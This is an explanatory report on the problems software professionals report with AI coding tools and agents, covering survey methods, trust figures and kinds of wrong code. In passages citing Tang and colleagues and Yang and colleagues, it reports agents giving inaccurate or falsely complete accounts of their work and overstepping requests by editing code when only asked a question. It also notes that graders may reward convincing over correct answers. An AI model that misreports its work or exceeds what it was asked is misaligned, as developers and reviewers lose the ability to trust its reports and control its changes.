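# Limitations and risks that software professionals report when using generative AI in daily development work

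## What AI coding tools do and how professionals' reports are gathered

Generative AI coding tools write, explain and change software code based on a request in ordinary language or on code a programmer has already written. Most software professionals now use them, and many report the same problems: incorrect or insecure code, too little checking, weaker understanding of the code they ship, more work for reviewers, and uncertainty about who is responsible for the result. Judging these reports requires some knowledge of how software is made, what the tools do in that process, and how researchers collect the reports.

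### How a change reaches users

A program's source code is a set of text files that hold instructions for a computer. A team keeps these files in a shared store called a repository. To change the program, a developer makes a separate copy, called a branch, and writes and tries out the new code there. Some of this checking is automated with tests, which are small programs that give the code an input and compare the output with the expected answer. A test catches only the mistakes its author thought to look for, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

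The developer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code, submitted for approval. GitHub is the most common platform for storing code. According to its page *About pull requests*, colleagues can see a description of the change, the lines that differ, and the results of the automated checks, and can comment on individual lines. Someone other than the developer usually reads and approves the change, which is called code review. After approval, the team merges the change into the main version and deploys it, which means installing the new version where customers use it.

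Developers first used AI tools in this process to write code. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) points out that code finished sooner still has to go through testing, review, integration and deployment. The overall pace is unlikely to change much unless those steps change too.

### Completion, chat and agents

All the current tools use a large language model, a statistical model that engineers train on enormous quantities of text, including code. Given some text, the model computes which fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the step with the longer text. The starting text, or prompt, contains the developer's request and any project files the tool has included. The model receives no other information about the project. If a pricing rule exists only in a colleague's memory, or in a file that the tool left out, the model can match it only by chance.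 The code it produces is often correct, but the procedure does not include a check, so a person or another program has to run the code to test it.

Line completion came first. As the developer types, the tool proposes the rest of the line or a whole function, which the developer can accept or ignore. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) use the companies' original announcements to date completion with language models to Deep TabNine in 2019. They date its spread from GitHub Copilot, which GitHub previewed in June 2021 and opened to everyone a year later. The first Copilot worked within a single file and could not run code, according to *Programming by Chat* (2026).

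With a chat assistant, the developer asks in plain language for code or an explanation of an error, and can ask again if the answer is no good. ChatGPT brought chat assistants to a wide public in November 2022. According to Quispe and Xu, none of the common tools of mid-2023 could open a second file, run a test or read an error message unprompted, so the developer had to handle these steps. "AI coding assistant" usually refers to both completion and chat tools, since both suggest, explain or edit code while the developer stays in control.

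A coding agent carries out a whole task over many steps. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) define it as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the task to the model. The model's reply may include a request in a fixed format to search the files, edit one of them or run the tests. The harness carries out the request, after asking the developer's permission if the settings require it, and adds the result to the prompt for the model's next step. If a test fails, the prompt then includes the error message, and the agent can try again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete, so an agent can stop with the task half done.

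Devin, from the company Cognition, and the academic system SWE-agent introduced coding agents in the spring of 2024. Quispe and Xu date agents' arrival in the mass market to between November 2024 and May 2025, when the code editors Cursor and Windsurf offered them, followed by Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

The kinds of tool now overlap. Copilot and Cursor both began as assistants and now include agents, and *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's job as shifting from driver to reviewer as a result. Some agents now work in the background and open pull requests on their own. According to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), the tools have gained more access over time while developers check fewer of the individual actions. How much developers delegate is partly their choice, though. Robbes and colleagues cite a study of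 19 developers who used Cursor, in which some tried to hand over the entire task, while others split it up and had the agent solve one piece at a time.

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers enter discount codes at checkout. The agent searches the repository, edits the files that calculate the price, writes a few tests, runs them and opens a pull request. A colleague reads the change and approves it. The shop deploys it that afternoon, and every order then passes through the new code.

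### Limitations and risks

A limitation is something the tool does badly now, and a risk is a harm that may follow from using it. For example, an agent's tendency to miss unwritten rules about which discounts a customer may combine would be a limitation, and the risk would be that the shop might sell goods below cost for a week. The harm happens only if the mistake gets past the tests, the reviewer and the developer's own reading.

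Some risks arise even when the tool has no limitations. A developer who uses a flawless agent for every change to the checkout code may be unable to explain how the checkout works after a year. Better models therefore reduce limitations without necessarily reducing risks, and people may be tempted to check a tool's work less when it rarely fails.

Research often divides the problems into short-term and long-term ones instead. Gurgul, Gubela and Lessmann (2026) reviewed 63 publications and surveyed 65 developers for *The State of Generative AI in Software Development*. They class unreliable output, poor quality control and security problems as short-term. Their long-term problems are the loss of deep technical knowledge, dependence on particular vendors, and technical debt (shortcuts in code that make later changes harder). This division only partly matches the one between limitations and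 risks, since a security flaw may exist for years before anyone exploits it. The difference between limitation and risk matters more for evidence, because anyone can test today whether a model writes faulty code, but finding out whether its users lose their skills means following them for a long time.

Professionals seldom distinguish the problems they have experienced from the risks they fear. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners what challenges they faced. The answers included both incorrect output, which people had encountered, and over-reliance, which many may only have feared.

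### Surveys and interviews

Most of professionals' reports come from surveys, which are cheap and reach many people. For some questions, such as what developers worry about, asking them is nearly the only method. Survey answers are self-reports, meaning they record what people say about their own work rather than what someone has measured.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has run the best-known survey every year since 2011, and anyone may answer it. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to see it. Developers who have replaced the site with a chatbot may never see the invitation. Up to 2025 the company asked about AI tools in the "development process"; in 2026 it asked about "AI tools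 or AI agents in your role at work" and dropped the question that had identified professional developers. Part of any change between 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from the new wording.

Weighting can correct some of the bias in who answers a survey. For its *Developer Ecosystem Survey 2025* (2025), JetBrains, which sells programming software, used answers from outside advertisements and referrals as a baseline. It adjusted the rest of its 24,534 responses to match that baseline by region, employment and programming language, then cut the share of its own customers by a tenth because they might be keener to finish the questionnaire. JetBrains acknowledges that some bias probably remains. Weighting works only for traits that have been measured in the whole population, and nobody has measured enthusiasm for AI that way.

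Academic surveys are smaller and rely on personal contacts. Giray and colleagues sent theirs to people in their professional networks, who passed it on, and received 204 usable responses from 37 countries. They approached at most two people in any organisation, which gives the sample some variety. Their statistics look more precise than they are. For example, they report an interval less than half a percentage point wide for the share of respondents who use generative AI, but even a random sample of 204 people would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The narrow interval is consistent with one calculated for the average of their 1,000 computer-generated resamples, which would narrow as more resamples were drawn, regardless of how many people answered.

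Low response rates are another reason to doubt survey results. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about what they gained from AI. About 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, but its own staff and their acquaintances replied at a much higher rate.

It is also unclear whether people can accurately report their own gains from AI. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who knew of that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the 2026 survey. METR leans weakly towards the view that this knowledge made them more realistic, but acknowledges that they may have overcorrected. Reports of concrete events are still useful, because remembering that an agent deleted some tests is much easier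 than estimating how long last month's work would have taken without AI.

Interviews show in more detail how a problem arises, because the interviewer can ask what happened next, what the developer tried, and why the reviewer missed it. But interview studies are smaller. Robbes and colleagues mention one on Copilot with 17 developers, who stressed the need to understand the tool's limits and worried about its effect on learning. A sample of 17 can show that a worry exists and explain why, but it can hardly show how common the worry is. Large projects try to get both detail and a large sample. For the Google report, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) combined nearly 5,000 survey responses with more than 100 hours of qualitative material.

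### Work records, experiments and tests of models

Work records are the data that software work produces, mainly the log of changes and pull requests in a repository. They show what people did, on a far larger scale than any survey can. Line-completion tools left almost no record of which code they had written, so researchers often had to compare code from before and after Copilot's release and assume that nothing else had changed. Changes made by agents often carry the agent's name, which makes them easier to identify. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests from five agents across about 61,000 repositories.

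The signatures are often missing. Developers can switch them off, and Robbes and colleagues found that over 40 percent of projects with some sign of a coding agent had no such sign in the individual changes. The final code also does not show whether a person reviewed it carefully or approved it with little checking.

Merge rates can mislead because coding tools open pull requests at different stages of the work. As of October 2025, projects had merged 86.6 percent of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only 63.2 percent of those from Copilot. Codex revises its work privately before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft early and revises it publicly. Excluding drafts raises Copilot's rate to 93.1 percent.

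It is also hard to establish causes from records. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub and found that they worked in more programming languages after they started using Claude Code. But a developer may well install the agent because a project in an unfamiliar language has come up, so Quispe and Xu do not call the increase a settled effect of the tool.

A controlled experiment deals with that problem by assigning AI use at random. METR had developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With enough tasks, a difference in time between the two groups should come from the AI. The method depends on people agreeing to work without AI, and by late 2025 many no longer would. In an update on its second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) reports that some developers refused to take part and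 that 30 to 50 percent of those it surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore lost the cases in which AI probably helped most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have hurt recruitment. Some participants worked on other things while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

In benchmarks, researchers give a model a fixed set of tasks and grade the output automatically, with no professional involved. HumanEval, from 2021, tests whether a model can write single functions, while SWE-bench tests whether it can fix reported problems in real repositories. Quispe and Xu use SWE-bench to show how quickly agents improved: the best model of late 2023 solved 1.96 percent of the tasks, and by May 2025 the best solved more than 70 percent of a human-validated set. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, which makes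 them the cleanest evidence about limitations. However, they favour tasks that a machine can grade, and METR notes a common concern that they overstate what models achieve in ordinary work. They also provide little evidence about risks that depend on human behaviour, such as careless review.

### Who pays for the evidence, and how long it lasts

Many of the large surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Google sells AI models, and a researcher at GitHub, which sells Copilot, wrote a chapter of Google's report. Findings of distrust, on the other hand, suit Stack Overflow's business, because the web page that carries its *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) also advertises the company's archive of answers as a way to improve AI "performance and trust". A commercial interest does not make a result false, and Google's previous report linked AI use to slower and less stable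 software delivery. Stack Overflow and JetBrains both publish their anonymised survey responses, so outsiders can repeat the calculations.

The age of the data is a harder problem. Giray and colleagues list earlier surveys with the dates of their data. The largest, of 2,047 Copilot users, took place in February and March 2022, and another, of 737 Microsoft employees, dates from April 2023. Respondents to these two surveys could not have been describing today's coding agents. Experimental results become outdated just as quickly, and METR believes that developers in early 2026 gained more speed from AI than its measurements from early 2025 suggest. An error rate applies only to the model and harness tested, at the time of the test. Findings about how people read code they did not write, or how much attention a reviewer has left at the end of the day, probably stay valid longer.

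## What professionals worry about and how far they trust the tools

Professionals complain more about wrong code than about anything else in AI coding tools. The ranking of their other worries depends on the question asked, and wording affects reported trust even more. Stack Overflow (2025) announced that year's survey under the headline "Trust in AI at an All Time Low", but Stack Overflow (2026) reported that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in the output. Understanding this difference requires comparing the questions the company asked.

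### The problems that developers report most

Stack Overflow (2025) asked developers which problems they had run into when using AI tools, allowing multiple answers. Of the 31,476 who replied, 66 percent chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", meaning code that looks correct and may run but fails some requirement. For example, an online shop's checkout code might accept expired discounts. The next most common complaint, at 45.2 percent, was that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. One in five had become less confident in their own problem-solving, 16.3 percent found it hard to understand how or why the code worked, and only 4 percent had run into no problems. Almost a quarter of these respondents did not use AI tools regularly, so the share of regular users who have encountered almost-right code is probably higher than 66 percent.

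Stack Overflow's blog post *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) gives different figures for the same survey, with 45 percent for almost-right code and 66 percent for people who spend more time fixing it. The writer seems to have swapped the two numbers. The results page is the better source because it prints each answer next to its share.

Web developers were still complaining about inaccurate output in 2026. Sacha Greif runs the State of Web Dev AI survey, which collected their answers in the first half of that year. In a conference talk, *The State of AI for Web Development*, Greif (2026) reported that their top pain point was hallucinations and inaccuracies. (A hallucination is output that states or uses something that does not exist, such as an invented function.) The 2025 survey did not offer that answer, so the results can't show whether the complaint has become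 more or less common. Every other leading pain point except cost became less common, and Greif takes this decline as a sign of improvement. Some of it may come from people choosing the new answer instead of an old one.

Greif's respondents complain about AI tools but rely heavily on them. According to the survey summary reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), AI wrote 56 percent of the 7,258 respondents' code, up from 28 percent a year earlier. (Greif's own post gives 54 percent.) A survey about AI probably attracts developers who already use it and care about it, according to the summary. Their complaint about accuracy is more telling because they probably lean towards AI.

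### Letting people name or rank their concerns

Stack Overflow's list of frustrations did not include security, privacy or cost, so respondents could report these only by writing them in. Overall, 11.6 percent of respondents wrote in something of their own.

In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) asked 131 software professionals in 14 countries an open question about any limitations they had personally experienced when using a language model for coding at work. The most common complaints were that the model had too little awareness of context, struggled with complex logic, and produced buggy or insecure code. Several participants had to repeat instructions that the model had lost track of. Less frequent answers included hallucination, over-reliance, weaker critical thinking and legal concerns.

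The paper doesn't give counts for these complaints, so readers can't tell whether the leading one was far ahead. The categories also overlap. If a model loses track of an instruction and then writes a faulty function, the developer might report either problem, and the choice would determine the answer's category. ChatGPT first sorted the answers, and two researchers then corrected the results.

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) asked professional engineers who were using AI coding assistants to rank seven concerns: quality, readability, maintainability, security, dependency, learning curve and "other". The first round, in October 2024, had 158 participants, 41 percent of whom lived in New Zealand. The second, in April 2025, had 101 participants, 95 of whom had also taken part in the first.

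Quality ranked first in both rounds, followed by security. The share who put quality first fell from 44 to 36 percent, while the share who chose maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand, correct and extend the code later, rose from 3 to 19 percent (from roughly 5 people to roughly 19). Among the 89 people whose two rankings could be compared, only maintainability's ranking changed by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.003). Testing several concerns at once makes a chance finding more likely, but this result remains significant after correcting for seven tests.

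Quality's fall in the ranking is weaker evidence, because one concern can only rise if another drops. Engineers may have been just as unhappy with the quality of the code in April as in October. Concern about maintainability could plausibly rise with experience, because a bug can show up the same day, while code that is hard to change causes trouble only when someone has to change it. But 82 percent of the people who took part in both rounds had changed their combination of tools by April, and the study cannot separate the effects of new tools and more experience.

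DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, interviewed eight professionals for about 90 minutes each and asked what worried them about using AI at work, apart from accuracy (Storer, 2025, *Concerns beyond the accuracy of AI output*). All eight had at least one such concern. Five mentioned data privacy, and five mentioned deskilling, the loss of their own coding ability. Four mentioned job losses, four mentioned malicious use, and four mentioned changes to the culture of software development, such as whether people would still get credit for a clever solution.

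Counting how many interviewees raised a concern can hide what they meant by it. Some of the people worried about privacy had employers who paid for tools whose terms rule out training on customer data. One interviewee did not believe this promise and suspected a loophole in the wording. The four who brought up job losses did not think their own jobs were at risk. They connected the idea mainly with news headlines, and one interviewee expected AI only to create jobs. A questionnaire with a box for "job losses" would probably have grouped these people with those who expected to lose their own jobs.

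Greif's survey shows most clearly that the concerns people report depend on the question, because it asked the same pool of respondents about both their tools and AI in general. They chose hallucinations and inaccuracies when asked about their tools, but ranked job loss first when asked about AI in general, where military use also scored high (Greif, 2026, *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*).

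| Source | What people answered | Form of the question | Top answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | Problems met when using AI tools | Fixed list, any number of answers | Almost-right code (66%), slower debugging (45.2%) |
| Greif, 2026 | Pain points with AI tools | Fixed list | Hallucinations and inaccuracies |
| Greif, 2026 | General AI risks | Fixed list | Job loss |
| Santos and colleagues, 2025 | Limitations personally experienced | Free text | Limited context, complex logic, buggy or insecure code |
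| Vella and Blincoe, April 2025 | Concerns about using assistants | Ranking of seven | Quality (36% put it first), then security |
| Storer, 2025 | Concerns other than accuracy | Interview | Data privacy and deskilling (5 of 8 people each) |

Incorrect or poor-quality output ranks at or near the top in every study that asked about the tools and allowed that answer. This agreement is hard to attribute to question wording, because it holds across a tick-list, a ranking and free text. The studies do not agree as closely on what comes second. Security is missing from one list, second in the ranking, and grouped with ordinary bugs in the free-text study. Privacy is the top concern in the interviews but was not among the seven concerns that Vella and Blincoe offered.

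In its 2025 survey, Stack Overflow also asked whether respondents agreed with a series of statements about AI agents. Of those who responded, 87 percent were concerned about the accuracy of the information and 81 percent about the security and privacy of data. But only 31 percent of respondents used agents at work, so much of this concern must have come from people with no working experience of them. It was also easy to agree with both statements, because respondents didn't have to decide whether privacy worried them more than accuracy, as they would have in a ranking.

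### What trust means

Trusting a coding tool means acting on its output without checking all of it, when a mistake would have consequences. Survey questions about trust tend to cover different parts of this definition.

Trust in accuracy is a belief about how often a tool's output is correct across tasks. Trust for a task is a willingness to rely on the output for one particular job, and it depends on the error rate, the damage an error could do and how easily someone could spot it. A developer who believes a tool is right nine times out of ten might let it write a script to rename files but not let it change an online shop's checkout code. Willingness to use a tool requires much less trust of either kind, since a developer can ask for a draft, throw most of it away and still find it useful.

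Surveys often also ask whether people feel favourably towards AI tools, which differs from asking whether they trust them, since people can like a tool that makes mistakes. Finding out whether trust is justified requires comparing it with the tool's actual error rate, which none of these questions can measure.

Santos and colleagues asked 131 people how effective language models were at improving their coding efficiency. On a five-point scale, 88 percent chose one of the top two points and nobody chose the bottom one. The researchers also asked whether they would be comfortable using generated code in production (the live system that customers use) without human validation. To this, 53 percent said no, 21 percent said only for non-critical tasks, and 26 percent said yes. These answers are consistent, since people can find a tool useful without being willing to rely on its unchecked code where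 mistakes have serious consequences.

### Trust in accuracy in 2025

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey asked how much respondents trusted the accuracy of the output from AI tools. Of the 33,244 who answered, 33 percent trusted it (3.1 percent highly and 29.6 percent somewhat) and 46 percent distrusted it (19.6 percent highly and 26.1 percent somewhat). The remaining 22 percent or so presumably chose a neutral answer.

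Distrust was 43 percent among developers with one to five years of experience and 47 percent among those with more than ten. The company correctly calls the experienced group the most cautious, but the difference is only a few points.

A year earlier, 43 percent had trusted the tools, according to LeadDev (2025), and 31 percent had distrusted them, according to Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*. Stack Overflow later mentioned in *A look back before we look forward* (2026) that a neutral option new to the 2025 survey had redistributed some of the answers. This is a little puzzling, because the 2024 figures add up to only 74 percent, so about a quarter of respondents must have given some other answer that year too. A new neutral option should draw people away from both sides, so it could help explain why trust fell by 10 points, but not why distrust rose by 15. The growth in distrust therefore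 looks genuine, at least among the people who answered. Different people answer each year, so individual developers did not necessarily change their minds.

The company's blog post has different numbers here as well, with trust falling from 40 percent to 29. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) prints both 29 percent and 33 percent within a few lines of each other. Both of the blog's figures are three or four points too low compared with the results page. Leaving out the few people who trusted the tools highly would produce about that gap, though this explanation is only a guess. The results page again shows how its figures were calculated, while the blog does not.

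The commentary on the results page does not always match the figures. According to the commentary, 29 percent of professional developers thought AI tools struggled with complex tasks, down from 35 percent in 2024. In the figures underneath, 29 percent is the share who rated the tools good or very good at complex tasks, and 41 percent rated them bad or very poor.

*My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025), a smaller academic survey, had results consistent with the answers to the question about accuracy. It found that only about a quarter of developers expressed confidence in AI-generated code.

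### Did trust rise from 31 to 87 percent?

For 2026, Stack Overflow dropped the word "accuracy" and asked how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their workflow. It also replaced the scale running from trust to distrust with a set of conditions. The survey had 30,903 responses in all, and 14,304 people answered this question:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
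| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company describes the result as a "huge increase" in trust, from 31 percent to more than 87 percent. The 87 percent figure combines all four answers that begin with "I trust it", including the one limited to low-risk tasks. Someone who trusts output only after checking it may have a low opinion of its accuracy, so a developer who "somewhat distrusted" the tools in 2025 could have picked "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

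No way of grouping the answers makes the old and new results comparable, because the old question was about a general belief and the new one is mostly about trust for a task. The choice of grouping also changes the result greatly. If only people who trusted AI for many tasks are counted as trusting it, the 2026 figure is 23 percent, compared with 33 percent before. Concluding that trust fell by 10 points would be as unsound as a conclusion based on any other grouping.

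The starting figure of 31 percent is also odd, because it matches neither the 33 percent on the 2025 results page nor the 29 percent in the blog post. It matches the share Shein reports for *distrust* in 2024, though this may be a coincidence.

The two years probably also differed in how many non-users answered. In 2025, about a fifth of the people who answered the trust question did not use AI tools. The response counts show this, since 21.5 percent of the 33,662 people who answered the question about use were non-users, and nearly as many people answered the one about trust. In 2026, only 74 people chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools". Some non-users may have chosen "I do not trust it for most work tasks" instead, but fewer of them probably answered. If so, the comparison is partly between users in 2026 and a mixture of users and non-users in 2025, which would make trust look higher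 in 2026 even with identical wording.

The question about general attitudes changed less, and the answers to it shifted only slightly between 2025 and 2026. The share of respondents with a favourable view of using AI tools in their work fell from 72 percent in 2024 to 59.7 percent in 2025, then rose to 62.0 percent in 2026. In that last year, unfavourable views also rose slightly, from 20.4 to 21.5 percent. The share with a very favourable view rose more, from 22.9 to 31.6 percent. Trust may well have risen too, since the tools improved a great deal over that year, but measuring the rise would have required repeating the earlier trust question.

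### Why developers use tools they distrust

Many developers who use AI tools, even if only occasionally, also distrust their output. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 78.5 percent of respondents used AI tools at least occasionally and 45.7 percent distrusted their accuracy. Together these exceed 100 percent, so at least about 24 percent of respondents did both. In a 2025 survey of 1,095 developers who use Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, 88 percent used AI at least monthly and 45 percent distrusted the output, so at least a third did both.

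The same calculation doesn't work for daily use with the 2025 figures, because only 47.1 percent of respondents used AI every day. But in 2026, Stack Overflow found that 80 percent of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, while fewer than 7 percent trusted it for important decisions. If much the same people answered both questions, at least 70 percent used AI daily without trusting it for important decisions.

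In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 65 percent of respondents relied on AI at least a moderate amount and more than 80 percent felt more productive, but some remained cautious about it. Google calls this a "trust and productivity paradox".

A developer could reasonably distrust a tool that fails half the time and still use it all day, because such a tool can save time on average. Suppose a function takes *w* minutes to write by hand and *c* minutes to request from the tool and check. The tool's result is correct with probability *p*, and if it is wrong, the developer discards it and writes the function by hand. The expected time with the tool is then *c* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which is less than *w* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*w*. If writing takes 30 minutes and requesting and checking take 6 in total, the tool saves time on average as long as it is right more than 20 percent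 of the time.

The slower the checking, the more often the tool has to be right to be worth using. If asking and checking take 24 of the 30 minutes, it has to be right more than 80 percent of the time. This would explain why nearly half of the respondents in 2026 made their trust depend on easy verification. It also fits how developers use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), they mostly use it to write code in areas they know well and seldom to run live systems.

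The calculation understates the tools' value in one respect, because a wrong answer can still be useful. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants found that a "wrong-but-close answer" could point to the next thing to search for. But the calculation also assumes that the developer catches every mistake. The damage from a missed error can far exceed the value of the time saved, as it would if the online shop sold goods below cost for a week. The calculation would have to include the chance of missing an error multiplied by the damage it does, which can outweigh everything else for critical code.

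People who use the tools constantly can therefore have strict rules about them. One engineer in the same study almost never let AI write production code, and never kept code that they did not understand or would not have written themselves. Another asked an AI chat for help but always looked for confirmation elsewhere before staking their reputation on the answer. In April 2025, the participants whose main concern was becoming dependent on the tools also reported the largest gains in productivity.

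It is unclear how long such rules last. By the second round, some of the engineers were spending more time on checking, and one said they now asked whether each piece of code was correct, maintainable and secure, or just a hallucination. Others had relaxed, including one who recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, "with a lot more fact checking".

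## Code that is wrong or only almost right

Code is right or wrong only in relation to a requirement, meaning something the program has to do. A function that takes 20 percent off a price is wrong if the shop wants £20 off. Some requirements appear in the developer's request or the project's files, but many are expectations that nobody has written down. Code can therefore do exactly what the developer asked for and still be wrong for the business that runs it. This probably explains part of the complaint about "almost right" code in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey.

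### Kinds of wrong output

The failures that professionals report differ most in how soon somebody notices them. The online shop can illustrate each kind:

| Failure | Example | What usually reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | A missing bracket stops the checkout page from loading | An error message within seconds |
| Hallucinated function | The code calls a function that the payment library has never had | An error message when that line runs |
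| Code that runs but misses a requirement | Expired discount codes still work | A careful reader, a customer or the accounts |
| Needless additions | A request for one discount field produces a loyalty-points system as well | A reader who compares the change with the request |
| False claim of completion | The agent reports that discounts work on phones, but it changed only the desktop page | Somebody who tries it on a phone |

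A hallucinated function can stay hidden for longer than the table suggests. Languages such as Java normally refuse to build a program that calls a missing function. A Python program starts normally and fails only when it reaches the line in question, so an invented function in the refund code may cause no trouble until the first refund. (Invented package names are also a security problem.)

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions with coding tools from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93 percent genuine. An episode could fall into more than one category. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 percent of the episodes, misread what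 the developer wanted in 27 percent, reported its own work inaccurately in 23 percent, and produced faulty code in 18 percent. In 10 percent it had gone beyond the request, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it.

Faulty code is probably more common than this ranking suggests. Developers can fix a small bug in the editor without mentioning it in the log, but they are likely to complain in the chat when the agent ignores an instruction. The developers in this sample also all chose to publish their logs, so it leans towards enthusiasts.

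### How the errors arise

Tang and colleagues found that in 44 percent of the episodes in which an agent misread a developer's intent, the developer had left something important out of the request. One developer asked for pagination, meaning a long list split into parts, and wanted separate pages with buttons to move between them. The agent built a page that kept loading more items as the user scrolled. Both are reasonable readings of the word, but the agent didn't ask which one the developer meant.

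Other errors come from limited context. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, and a long session eventually exceeds that limit. The usual remedy is to replace the older part with a summary. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, each summary may leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI's coding agent can now keep notes and search the older text instead. Agents also often start editing before they have read enough of the project. Tang and colleagues attribute 11 percent of all episodes to this and only 4 percent to lost context.

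Their largest category of cause, at 36 percent, is failure to follow a clear instruction, which describes the failure more than it explains it. They could not identify a cause for another 27 percent. The evidence is therefore much weaker on causes than on what went wrong.

Training probably contributes too. After a model has learned from existing text, its makers have people or programs score its answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what scores well. If the grader cannot tell a correct answer from a merely convincing one, both get the same score. Scoring can also favour guessing. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" whenever it has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses a point, the average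 becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and guessing scores better only when the model is right more than half the time.

Tang and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with agents, because a grader can check whether code passes its tests more easily than whether the agent followed a developer's wishes or reported its work honestly. They did not test this explanation.

### A discount code that passes its tests

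Even a good set of tests covers only part of a requirement. Suppose the online shop sells a jacket for £100 that cost it £60, and has two discount codes, SPRING20 for 20 percent off and WELCOME30 for 30 percent off. Everyone in the marketing team knows that a customer may use one code per order, but the developer's request does not mention it. The agent writes a function that takes a price and a code and returns the reduced price. The checkout page runs this function whenever the customer enters a code. The agent then writes three tests:

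| Test | Expected price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| SPRING20 on a £100 jacket | £80 | £80 |
| WELCOME30 on a £100 jacket | £70 | £70 |
| An expired code on a £100 jacket | £100 | £100 |

All three pass. Then a customer enters both codes. The function takes 20 percent off £100, which leaves £80, and then 30 percent off £80, which leaves £56, so the shop sells the jacket for £4 less than it paid.

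The agent based both the code and the tests on the same request, so the rule is missing from both. Adding more tests with one code each would not have helped, because they would all pass. Measuring test coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run, would not have helped either, because these three tests may well run every line of the function. To write a test with two codes, somebody would have had to think of the rule, and a developer who had thought of it would probably have put it in the request.

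Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a real case of this kind. A developer wanted new, rebuilt and recovered database tables to have the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables that already had the new type of key, the code stopped early without checking whether the indexes existed.

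### Why almost-right code can cost more than broken code

Code that fails at once usually takes little effort to fix. The error message often includes the line number, the developer still remembers the task, and an agent can read the message and try again. Among the visibly resolved problems in Tang and colleagues' data, agents corrected 20 percent of malformed commands and similar slips without a complaint from the developer, compared with 3 percent of problems overall. Commands that fail usually produce an error message straight away. The comparison is based on few cases, since agents corrected only about 45 problems unprompted in the whole dataset.

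A missing bracket takes a developer a few minutes to fix, but almost-right code can go unnoticed while other work builds on it. The reviewer approves the discount function, the shop deploys it, and other developers write code that relies on it. If 50 customers combine the two codes in the first week, each pays £56 instead of the £70 they would have paid with the better code alone, and the shop loses £700. The customers are unlikely to complain. Whoever notices the gap in the accounts has no error message to start from, and after finding the cause they still have to correct the sales figures and decide what to do about unshipped orders.

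This comparison depends on the broken code failing before release. A crash in the live checkout stops every sale and could easily cost more than £700. Plenty of almost-right code is harmless, such as code that makes a button slightly the wrong shade of blue. Almost-right code is expensive when the mistake matters and nothing draws attention to it.

### How small errors add up

Agents make this worse because a single request now covers many decisions. Adding discount codes might involve 20 of them, such as which file to edit, how to round a price and what to do when a customer cancels an order. Suppose the agent gets each decision right 98 percent of the time and the decisions are independent, meaning that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely. The chance that all 20 are right is then

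0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about one task in three contains at least one mistake. With 50 decisions, only 36 percent of tasks would be free of mistakes. To get all 20 decisions right in 95 percent of tasks, the agent would need to be right 99.74 percent of the time on each.

Real decisions are not independent. Tang and colleagues found that a session had a problem 52 percent of the time when the previous session in the same repository had one, and 34 percent of the time when it did not. Confusing projects could produce this pattern, as could developers who write vague requests or object readily. If mistakes also cluster within tasks while average accuracy stays at 98 percent, more than 67 percent of tasks will have no mistakes, and the rest will tend to have several each. In the extreme case, where the decisions in a task are either all right or all wrong, 98 percent of tasks would have no mistakes.

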